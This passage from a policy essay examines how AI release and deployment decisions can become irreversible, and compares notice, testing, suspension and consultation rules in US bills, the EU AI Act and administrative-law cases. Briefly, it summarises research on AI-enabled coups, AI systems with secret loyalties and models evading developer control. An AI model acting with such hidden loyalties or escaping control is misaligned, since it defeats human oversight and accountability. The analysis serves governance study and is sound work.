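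The harm from published weights may not be permanent. As better models appear, an old one gives attackers less of an advantage, and defenders can repair the vulnerabilities it can find. They cannot do this for every danger. Making people resistant to a new disease takes much longer than updating software, which companies can do within days.

### Dependence and concentrated power

Physical irreversibility means that nobody can undo an outcome, such as a death or the copying of a file. With lock-in, somebody could reverse the decision, but dependence or concentrated power makes it unlikely that they will.

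The June suspension showed how early dependence can begin. The British MP Alistair Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying, companies were testing and hospitals were piloting (CXM, 2026). A hospital can easily abandon a pilot after three days, but after three years it may have reorganised its work around the model and lost the staff who knew how to manage without it. A minister would then have to weigh the danger of the model against the harm to patients from losing it, and might reasonably leave it running.

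Developers face similar financial pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic agreed to computing deals worth up to $517bn in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A developer can cancel a training run, but it may have to pay for the computers anyway. The suspension was also expensive for Anthropic, and NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) mentions critics who thought it had given Chinese developers time to catch up. Rozenshtein thought the government also had a reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could undermine confidence in the American AI industry. These pressures mattered after only a few days, and they would be much stronger for a model that a large part of the economy depended on.

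Political lock-in could be even harder to reverse. Past regimes ended partly because rulers died and their successors wanted different things. AI systems need not die, and their owners could store exact copies to check whether later versions had drifted from the original aims. *AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) considers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a human can. It argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution that relied on such AI and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

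The argument is that such an institution would be possible, not that it is likely. It also requires AI systems that faithfully keep to the aims their makers chose, which nobody can yet guarantee. But it gives a reason to doubt the assumption that a bad political decision will eventually come to an end because all previous ones did.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a shorter route to lock-in. Illegal attempts to seize power have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and many have failed because some refused. If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, a leader would need fewer people to agree. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to a particular leader, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful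 AI capabilities.

All three could arise through internal use, without any public release. They also threaten accountability in a way that other harms do not. A legislature might keep all its legal powers to question and punish the people responsible, but these powers work only if officials, police and soldiers carry out its decisions. If AI systems replaced enough of them, the legislature might be unable to make the person it summoned attend its October hearing.

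Unlike the publication of weights, lock-in usually has no obvious point after which it can't be undone. A government might allow a series of releases and contracts, each easy to cancel, and later find that it cannot practically cancel them all together. A reviewer who examines only one decision at a time could approve every step. Someone therefore has to review the decisions together periodically, checking how many essential services depend on one developer, whether those services could manage without it, and who has access to abilities that nobody else has.

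### Keeping correction possible

Staged release, expiry dates and tested rollback can all make a decision easier to correct later. A simple calculation shows what a staged release can achieve. Suppose a flaw comes to light on average once in every *n* uses, that people use the model *u* times a day, and that withdrawing it takes *d* days once someone has found the flaw. About *n* + *ud* uses then take place before the withdrawal. If *n* is one million, the numbers are:

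| Type of release | Withdrawal takes three days | Withdrawal takes six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full release, 10 million uses a day | 31 million uses | 3.5 million uses |
| Limited trial, 100,000 uses a day | 1.3 million uses | about 1 million uses |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a small trial and a fast withdrawal are partly substitutes. A trial greatly reduces the number of uses after the flaw is found, but it doesn't reduce the million uses before that. In this example, a trial also takes ten days to reveal the flaw, compared with less than three hours for the full release, so a week-long trial may well end before revealing it.

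Trusted partners are less likely to do harm during a trial, but they may never try what an attacker would try immediately, so the trial should include people whose job is to attack the model. It should also have an end date, because restricting access for long periods could create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about, particularly if one official controls the list of users.

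An expiry date is more useful against lock-in. If permission to run a model in hospitals ends after two years unless a regulator renews it, stopping its use doesn't require political will, but continuing requires a justification. Renewal can still become routine. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then extended them repeatedly before some lapsed in 2020. An expiry date probably needs to be paired with a working alternative to the model. Otherwise the regulator will face the same choice as the minister above and renew the permission for the same reasons. An expiry date can also end the legal right to use a model whose weights have been published, but it can't remove the copies.

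Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a system is only a claim until someone has used or tested it, and they want developers to test theirs in front of an independent observer. The June suspension was in effect an unplanned test, and it revealed two weaknesses. Anthropic could switch the models off for everyone, but not only for foreign nationals. Rozenshtein also pointed out that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. A rehearsal might have revealed both weaknesses earlier and with much less disruption.

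Customers suffered less than they might have because Anthropic's other models stayed available. This is a good reason to keep an older model running for some time after a new one replaces it. A developer could also rehearse by moving a small share of its users to the older model for a day and seeing what breaks. Hospitals and other essential services would need their own rehearsals, since only they can find out whether their staff still know how to work without the model.

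Rollback must also be fast enough for the system it is meant to stop. Anthropic's draft bill would give independent evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the government, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That may be quick enough for a flaw in a chatbot, but an AI agent could do a great deal of damage in that time. For agents, it makes more sense to choose the conditions for a stop in advance and make it automatic. Stock exchanges already suspend trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount, so that nobody has to decide in a panic.

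The table below gives the last moment when a check on each type of decision could still prevent most of the permanent harm. An earlier check would often take fewer resources.

| Decision | What somebody can undo | What remains | Last moment at which a check could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | The developer can stop the run and delete the weights within hours | What the staff learned, and any stolen copies | Before anyone steals or uses the weights. A check on the training data has to come before the run |
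| Using a model internally | The developer can stop using it within hours, and can replace its work and retrain later models at a rising cost | Effects that nobody traced, and any power that its users gained | Before its work enters the next model or essential systems, and before a few people have abilities that nobody can counter |
| Giving a model tools and network access | The developer can cut off access within minutes if it notices a problem, but the owners of other systems must repair them | Information the model disclosed, and damage nobody has found | Before the first seriously harmful action, which may come too soon for a person to intervene |
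| Offering a model as a hosted service | The developer can withdraw it within hours, on its own initiative or under an order | What users learned, made or copied from its answers | Before a user obtains something dangerous. Later checks can limit further harm until dependence makes withdrawal too costly |
| Publishing the weights | Platforms can remove their copies, and defenders can repair some weaknesses | Private copies, with or without safeguards | Before publication. A check on the training data has to come before training |

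## Advance notice and testing before training or release

A check just before a developer publishes a model's weights can still prevent permanent harm, but outsiders can do one only if they know the release is coming. Developers usually keep their plans secret to hide them from rivals. A legislature that wants outside checks therefore has to require developers to notify someone outside the company early enough for the check to be done.

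### What a notice duty contains

A notice requirement must specify what triggers it, who receives the notice, how long the developer must wait, what evidence the developer must supply, and what happens if the recipient objects or does not reply. Suppose the law had required the AI authority in the earlier example to notify the legislative committee 30 days before publishing any model's weights. The committee would have heard about the March release in February and received test results, including results for versions of the model that testers had deliberately retrained to be dangerous. If the committee objected, the authority would have to reply in writing but could then publish. If the committee did nothing, the authority could publish on the thirtieth day. The committee would have a month to try to change the head's mind but could not stop the release.

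A mistake in any one part can make the duty useless. If the trigger were model size, the authority could publish a small but dangerous model without telling anybody. If the notice contained only a date, the committee would have nothing to object to.

Deciding what should trigger the duty is probably the hardest part. Before training, a developer knows how much computing power it will use but not what the model will be able to do. Most laws and bills therefore count computing operations, although the example of o1-mini showed that this is an unreliable guide to ability. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from June 2026, instead uses evidence of ability, such as evidence that a model can automate or greatly speed up AI research without prompting. This is closer to what legislators worry about, but developers could avoid the duty by not looking for such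 evidence.

### Rules already in force

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives outsiders very little warning. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish a report on each new model, but they may do so when they release it, and by then outsiders can no longer prevent the release. The report may still improve the decision to release, because somebody at the company has to write down the risks beforehand and a violation can lead to a penalty of up to $1m. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have largely the same reporting requirement.

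SB 53 also partly covers internal use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. By the time a summary arrives, the developer may have been using the model for weeks.

The European Union's AI Act requires earlier notice. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations meets the threshold. Developers plan their computing power well ahead, so they can often tell before training ends that a model will meet the threshold, and the Commission may learn of the model months before its release. However, the developer mainly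 has to show in the notice that the model meets the threshold, and can continue its work in the meantime.

More detailed evidence comes later. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model's risks by the time they put it on the market. If they act in good faith and supply an interim report, the full one can arrive up to 15 business days late. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which works for a hosted model but not for published weights. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse.

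The American order of 2 June 2026 lets officials test a model before release, but only if the developer agrees. Under the text published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, using a classified process for testing their ability to attack computer systems. A developer may therefore have to ask the government whether its model is covered. The order includes no similar test for biological dangers. It doesn't specify what officials may do if the results are worrying, and it creates no right enforceable in court.

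Ten days later, the government used export controls to stop Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did so in a letter that Harvard Law Review describes as secret and issued without warning. Within a week, Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, argued in his office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) that the move raised important questions for the whole American AI industry.

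American officials had tested the safeguards before the launch, so the government had notice. But it had no agreed way to object before the models were released, and when it changed its mind, it used a power Congress had written for exports. An order that gives officials access but no procedure for objecting may make surprise interventions like this more likely.

### Bills that would require testing

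Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act (S.5061), from July 2026, would make government access to covered models compulsory before release. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The bill covers any model that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks or that somebody could modify to do so. The second criterion suits open-weight models, which others can modify after release. After testing, the NSA would offer guidance that the developer could ignore.

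METR spent about 21 days evaluating GPT-5, so the period is not absurdly short. But King & Spalding note that release would not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and the bill provides no way to resolve disagreements about the results. A developer that refused access would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, or at least $36.5m over a year. That is about 2 per cent of average annual revenue for a company with revenue of $5bn over three years, so a larger company might decide to pay unless courts set the fine well above the minimum.

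Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (S.2938) that would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. The bill's text prohibits deployment by anyone who has not complied with the programme's requirements, and developers who break the rules would be fined at least $1m a day. Complying with a test is easier than passing one, but the bill would at least make it illegal to release an untested model.

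The American AI Security Act would go further by giving the tests some legal force. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, announced it in September 2026 and introduced it with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, developers would have to give the NSA access before a model's first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the agency could extend the review once, by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government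 missed its deadline.

### Powers to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, combines weak notice requirements with a strong power to stop the development and use of models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says developers would publish a report before or when they deploy a model, much as in California. But the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident that falls into certain categories.

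A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. These orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit looks like a response to the June letter, though an official who relied on export law might claim to be acting on different grounds.

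The Secretary can use this power before release only if somebody reports the danger. The bill partly provides for this by requiring the largest developers, those with revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of spending on AI development over three years, to hire a licensed auditor. The auditor could see their records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. A smaller developer of a frontier model would have no such auditor, so the Secretary might first hear of its model on the day it published the weights. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticizes the bill for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events.

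Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), releasing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification" of a model already in use. This definition is particularly useful for irreversible decisions because a developer that had hosted a model for a year would then have to assess and report its risks again when it published the weights. If the bill required that report 30 days earlier, it would provide notice before the irreversible release.

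Anthropic's draft bill has similar thresholds for harm but gives the decision to a judge. According to CNA, the Commerce Department could only ask the federal district court in Washington to halt a model, and no other official could suspend one. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A judge is a better safeguard against political abuse than a cabinet secretary, and American courts can issue temporary orders in urgent cases within a day or so. But the department would have to persuade the judge of a danger that had not yet caused harm, probably with evidence that the developer controlled.

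*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block a release and let the developer challenge the decision in court. The senators had published no text by mid-September. Senator Maria Cantwell wants continuous testing by government and outside groups but has left enforcement for later, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

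None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026, and any not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for rules on frontier models, but a Republican president could veto any bills they pass. The table lists the main rules and proposals roughly in order of what officials could do if they objected.

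| Rule or proposal | When officials learn about a model | If they object | If they run out of time | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | By the day of release | They cannot use it to stop the release | The developer does not have to wait | In force |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, if the developer agrees | They can advise | The order does not say | In force, but voluntary |
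| Secure AI Act (S.5061) | At least 21 days before release | They can advise | The developer can release the model | Before the Senate |
| American AI Security Act | Before release, with 30 or 60 days for review | The developer must generally follow their recommendations | The developer can release the model | In House committees |
| EU AI Act and its code | Within two weeks of the developer knowing that the model will meet the threshold, with a full report around release | They can require restriction or recall | The developer does not have to wait | In force, with a voluntary code |
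| Anthropic's draft | Within 72 hours of an evaluator finding an imminent risk | They can ask a judge to halt the model | The model continues unless a judge acts | Draft, shown to legislators by October |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | By the day of release, or earlier from an auditor at the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary can suspend the model | The suspension expires | In committee, and Trahan is rewriting it |

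### Notice before training

Most of these duties begin when a developer offers a model to others. By then, thieves may have copied the weights, or the developer may have used the model to build its successor. The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment excludes both internal use and giving a model to somebody mainly for development or evaluation. The Act's emergency power covers these activities, but its duty to publish a report does not.

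The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, but it would not cover the decision that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing.

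The United States briefly required notice at an earlier stage. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government if they were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They had to report their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected the weights, but they did not have to wait for permission. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, including plans for the next six months. Because the duty rested on an executive order, President Trump could end it without Congress, and he revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule or anyone had found out whether the duty worked. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* describes how little Congress has done since then to replace it.

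Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed turning this kind of notice into something stronger. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, dated the paper September 2024 but posted it in July 2025, when the American duty he wanted to build on no longer existed. His plan for training runs has three steps:

1. Companies tell the government about planned frontier training runs.
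2. Before each run, they submit a structured argument that it is acceptably safe, like the safety cases that operators write for nuclear power plants. It covers the abilities they expect, how they will protect the weights and how they will test the model. Independent assessors may comment.
3. Eventually, a regulator has to approve certain runs before they start, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

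A separate decision about release would come after evaluators had tested the finished model. Belfield suggests letting only compliant companies buy advanced chips in large quantities, which would make the rules hard to ignore.

Belfield thinks risk assessment would add little to companies' burden, because they already plan frontier runs carefully and each starts only one or two a year. This is plausible for notice but less so for approval, since a wait before each training run can put a developer further behind with every generation. The delay depends largely on when the review starts. If a developer prepares a run for three months and notifies the regulator at the beginning, a two-month review would hardly delay the run, while a four-month review would delay it by a month.

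Reviewers also can't test a model before it is trained, but they can check whether the training data contains dangerous biological information, whether the computers are secure against theft, and whether the company has agreed to pause at set points to test the model. They could therefore approve a run subject to conditions without predicting exactly what it would produce. But the plan relies on large training runs remaining the main source of progress. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made those runs harder to identify.

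A more radical proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public from it, according to Crowell & Moring. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would make a narrower change, adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These requirements would cover an important internal use of AI that duties based on release miss, but Trahan had not published the bill's text.

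### An older rule for dangerous experiments

The American government has required approval for some of its own experiments since the Cold War. In December 1977, President Carter signed Presidential Directive NSC-25, which covers scientific and technological experiments that might cause large-scale environmental harm. An agency planning such an experiment must notify the director of the White House science office early enough for a proper review and explain why the experiment matters and what it might do. The directive replaced one that President Kennedy issued in 1963, the year after an American nuclear test in space created a radiation belt that disabled several satellites.

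NSC-25 requires review of experiments that people could reasonably be expected to allege might have major and lasting effects, so an agency can't avoid review by concluding that its own experiment is safe. A similar rule for AI wouldn't require defining a dangerous model in advance, but critics could allege dangers to delay a project they disliked. The word "reasonably" would have to exclude such cases, and people would disagree about what it meant.

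The directive also covered launches of nuclear material into space, which are the best-known examples of its use. In October 1997, the White House approved the launch of the Cassini spacecraft, which carried about 33 kilograms of plutonium fuel. NASA had already built the spacecraft and planned to launch it that month. Refusing would have wasted an enormous amount of work, so it was a poor time to find out whether the risk was acceptable, even though NASA had studied it for years. An AI regulator that first considers a model after the developer has spent billions on training would face similar pressure to approve it.

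NSC-25 binds federal agencies, so it would be a better model for a public AI authority than for private companies. A similar rule could require the authority to get approval from elsewhere in government before publishing weights. The authority would lose some independence, but only over decisions that a later hearing could not reverse.

### Whether advice changes decisions

Giving notice to a body that cannot block a release can still change the decision if that body tells the developer something new. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre had found security weaknesses in its ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI repaired them within one business day. This happened after the product's release, but such advice would work at least as well before one. The advice was easy to take because the repair was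 quick and OpenAI had nothing to gain from leaving the weaknesses in place. Advice to delay a model for six months would be much harder to accept.

The limited launch of GPT-5.6 came closer to such a test. But the delay was short and came soon after the action against Anthropic, so it is weak evidence that a request works without a threat.

Merger law provides better evidence that notice matters when some threat does exist. Since 1976, American companies have had to notify the government of large mergers and wait, usually 30 days, while officials decide whether to challenge them in court. Congress introduced this rule largely because courts struggled to separate companies that had already merged. In 2001, it exempted many smaller mergers from the notice requirement, though they remained illegal if they harmed competition. The economist Thomas Wollmann found in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019)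 that investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors became more common.

Officials could still sue over the exempt mergers, so Wollmann's result suggests that losing advance notice considerably weakened their power to sue. It doesn't show that notice would have had much effect without that power. The result is still encouraging for a design like Anthropic's draft, in which officials have to persuade a court, provided that developers also have to warn officials before a release.

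Advice may also affect developers' decisions because they expect to answer for them later. If the NSA warns a company that its model can help people attack power stations, and the company releases it anyway, the company will find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have known. The warning makes an award of damages more likely and perhaps much larger. Warner's bill could therefore influence a company even though it gives the NSA no veto. This works only if the court can see the warning, and King & Spalding note that the bill does not explain how companies would take part in a classified review. The warning would also add little pressure if the company could never pay for the worst harm anyway.

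The reviewer needs a reason to give the warning, because an auditor paid by the developer may prefer to keep quiet. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors could lose their licences if models they had assessed turned out not to be acceptably safe. But an auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give auditors an incentive to put their objections in writing, although it may also encourage them to object to everything.

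Advance notice can help even if the developer ignores all the advice it receives. Thirty days before a model's release, officials could warn hospitals and power companies to fix the weaknesses it can exploit. In terms of the earlier example, this would prevent some of the harm or increase *r*, the share of harm that people can undo. Such warnings would work better for software threats than for biological ones.

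### When the deadline passes

The American AI Security Act lets a developer go ahead if the government fails to finish its review on time. Similarly, a company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency orders a halt. This default is sensible for drug trials because the agency can stop a trial later, when only a small number of people have taken the drug. It would be much less sensible for publishing a model's weights, which can reach people all over the world as soon as they are released.

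Before 2016, American law generally let a company start making a new industrial chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency acted. In 2016, Congress required the agency to reach a decision on each chemical before production begins. The agency has regularly missed its 90-day deadline since, and manufacturers have complained about the delays. Companies no longer benefit when the agency runs out of time, but they now wait longer to start production because it lacks staff.

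We can compare the defaults using the earlier worked example. As before, one model in ten is dangerous, a safe release is worth 20, a dangerous one causes a loss of 100, and a review period reduces the value of a safe release by 2. Suppose that a finished review catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and never blocks a safe one, but only half of reviews finish by the deadline. If a review is unfinished at the deadline, one default lets the developer go ahead, while the other makes it wait for a second period, which is always long enough to finish the review but reduces the value of a safe release by another 2.

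| Share of harm undone later (*r*) | No review | Go ahead at the deadline | Wait for a second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10.2 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 13.2 | 14.3 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 15.6 | 15.1 |

Waiting for the review to finish is clearly better than going ahead at the deadline if nobody can undo the harm. Going ahead at the deadline is never the best of the three options here. It beats waiting only when people can undo more than about 78 per cent of the harm, and in those cases it would have been better not to hold a review at all. This is because nobody can recover the time already spent. If a first period was worth the delay for an even chance of a finished review, a second period of the same length that is certain to finish it must be worth the delay too.

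This assumes that the second period is enough and that officials do not work more slowly because they have it. When the harm is fully irreversible, waiting remains worthwhile until the loss from the extra delay is a little more than four times the loss from the first period. Beyond that point, waiting is not worthwhile even if the review is certain to be finished. Officials who can extend a review indefinitely may well go past this point.

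The American AI Security Act's single extension is therefore better than either a strict 30-day limit or an open-ended wait. But the Act's default once the extension ends treats a hosted model and published weights alike, even though publishing weights is much harder to undo. Under a better rule, a developer that had given the reviewers everything they needed could offer the model as a hosted service to a limited number of customers once the deadline passed. It could publish the weights only after the review was complete, or after a judge had decided that the government had no good reason for the delay.

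## Compulsory consultation before a decision

Under most of the bills in the last section, only government officials or auditors would examine a model before its release. They might miss something that a virologist, a hospital engineer or another government would notice. A duty to consult lets such outsiders comment before the decision is made, and obliges the decision-maker to consider their comments. This may prevent a mistake, though Bovens would not call it accountability. The United States has decades of experience with two such duties, one for federal agencies that make rules and one for agencies whose projects affect the environment.

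### How notice and comment works

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules, and courts have since added a good deal to its short text. Suppose an agency wants to forbid developers to publish the weights of any model that fails a certain biological test. It would go through five steps:

1. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and names the law that gives it the power to act.
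2. It discloses the main studies and data behind the proposal. The Act does not clearly require this, but since the 1970s courts have reasoned that people cannot usefully criticise evidence they have not seen.
3. Anyone may send in written comments. The Act sets no minimum period, and agencies often allow 30 or 60 days.
4. The agency considers the comments and publishes the final rule with its reasons. It can reject an objection, but it has to answer the significant ones. If nobody could have anticipated the final rule from the proposal, it generally has to ask for comments again.
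5. People whom the rule harms can challenge it in court. Judges can set the rule aside if the agency skipped a step or reasoned badly, though they are not supposed to choose a policy for it.

The last step gives the others much of their force. In 1983, the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, because the road safety agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The agency issued a new version of the rule the following year. An agency that expects to be sued has a reason to take objections seriously while it can still act on them.

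However, these steps apply to general rules, not to decisions about a single case. An agency might have to consult on its test for releases but not on whether a particular model had passed. The Act also exempts military and foreign affairs functions, which could cover a good deal of AI policy. It does not bind private companies. A legislature that wanted consultation on individual releases would have to create a new duty.

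### Comments that come too late

Agencies in a hurry sometimes put a rule into force before asking for comments. In March 1978, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a list of areas that did not meet national air quality standards. The list took effect immediately and restricted the building of new factories in those areas. The EPA invited comments for the next 60 days. Steel companies and several states sued.

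In *United States Steel Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the part of the list that covered Alabama. The EPA argued that it had kept an open mind and had revised the list in September after reading the comments, but none of the revisions affected the areas in dispute. The court reasoned that an agency is more likely to consider alternatives seriously at an early stage, and it quoted an earlier judge who doubted that people would bother to comment on a *fait accompli*.

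The court also reasoned, more practically, that if late comments were good enough, any agency could skip the earlier consultation, invite comments afterwards, and reissue the rule before a court had time to act. Nobody could enforce the right to comment beforehand. For the same reason, the court would not excuse a failure to consult as harmless unless the omission clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the outcome.

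The Act lets an agency skip consultation for "good cause", when consulting would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The EPA relied on this exception because Congress had given it only 60 days to review the states' lists. The Fifth Circuit said that the exception is for cases where delay would do real harm, and that a deadline is not enough by itself. It also noted that the EPA had missed the deadline by a month.

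The Third, Eighth and D.C. Circuits also ruled against the EPA, while the Sixth and Seventh ruled for it. The courts disagreed partly about how long consultation would have taken. *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1980), the D.C. Circuit's ruling, compares their estimates. The Third Circuit thought the EPA could have published the states' own lists as proposals in December and finished by 15 April, about six weeks later than it did. The Seventh Circuit put the delay at five months or more, which would have left the states less than half a year to write their plans for cleaner air. Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the Seventh Circuit's ruling (1979) also mentions the continuing harm to people's health. The debate about AI review involves the same disagreement, since people who accept that outsiders should comment may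 still differ about how much a month's delay matters.

*Little Sisters of the Poor* concerned rules that three federal departments issued in 2017, letting more employers refuse, on religious or moral grounds, to cover contraception in their employees' health insurance. The rules took effect at once, and the departments asked for comments afterwards. A year later they issued final rules with only minor changes. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked both sets of rules, partly because the departments had not consulted properly.

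In *Little Sisters of the Poor Saints Peter and Paul Home v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court, which had asked whether the departments kept an open mind about the late comments. According to FindLaw's summary, the Supreme Court found no basis for that test in the Act. The interim rules had told people what the departments planned and asked for their views, and that was enough to make the final rules procedurally valid.

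This comes close to permitting the manoeuvre that the Fifth Circuit had warned about. But the Supreme Court did not decide whether the departments could lawfully skip consultation in 2017, so an agency that skips it still risks having a court block its interim rule. The departments also still had to give adequate reasons for the final rules. In August 2025, the district court found that they had not done so and therefore struck the rules down.

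For an irreversible decision, the interim period is the one that matters. Suppose the AI authority published a model's weights in March, invited comments until May and confirmed its decision in November. If the same law applied, the November decision might be valid, but people would already have been copying the weights for eight months. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning is therefore more persuasive for open-weight release than for air quality lists, which the EPA could revise.

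The good-cause exception suits a decision to suspend a model better than a decision to release one, because a regulator can restore access to a model it wrongly suspended. An AI consultation law could reasonably allow emergency restrictions without prior comment if they expired quickly, but allow no such exception for publishing weights.

### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, applies to individual projects as well as general policies. A federal agency that plans a major action with significant environmental effects has to write a draft impact statement that compares the action with alternatives, including doing nothing. It must publish the draft, take comments and answer them in a final statement before it decides.

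The statement has to identify any irreversible commitments of resources, as Sunstein explained, and courts have had to decide when an agency makes one. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), the government had sold oil and gas leases in two Montana forests without an impact statement. Some leases let the government forbid all activity on the surface, and the Ninth Circuit held that selling these did not yet commit the land. Under the others, the government could regulate drilling but not rule it out, so the court held that it should have written the statement before the sale. Hosting an AI model resembles selling the first type of lease, because the developer can still withdraw the model. Publishing the weights resembles selling the second, except that the developer can't even regulate how others use them.

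A decision-maker can also commit itself without doing anything physical. Federal officials signed an agreement to support a whale hunt by the Makah tribe in Washington State before they assessed its effects. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the Ninth Circuit ordered a new assessment because the officials had started the first one too late for it to be objective. An AI developer that has announced a release date, or promised the weights to a customer, might be similarly committed by the time it opens a consultation.

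The agency can go ahead however good the objections are. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), which concerned a ski resort, the Supreme Court said that the National Environmental Policy Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency complies with the Act if it admits that a project will do serious damage and explains why it wants the project anyway.

The Supreme Court narrowed the duty further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court faulted the board for not properly examining the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. All eight participating justices disagreed, three of them for narrower reasons. The majority held that the board did not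 have to study separate projects by others, and that courts should defer substantially to agencies on how much detail to include in a statement. It added that a flawed statement was not necessarily a reason to overturn the approval, unless a better one might have led the agency to reject the project.

If a legislature copied this law for AI, the *Seven County* limit could remove most of the new law's value. The main danger of publishing weights is what other people will do with them, just as the main climate effect of the railway would come from other people's oil. An AI law would have to state that the assessment covers foreseeable misuse and modification by others.

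### What comments and reviews have changed

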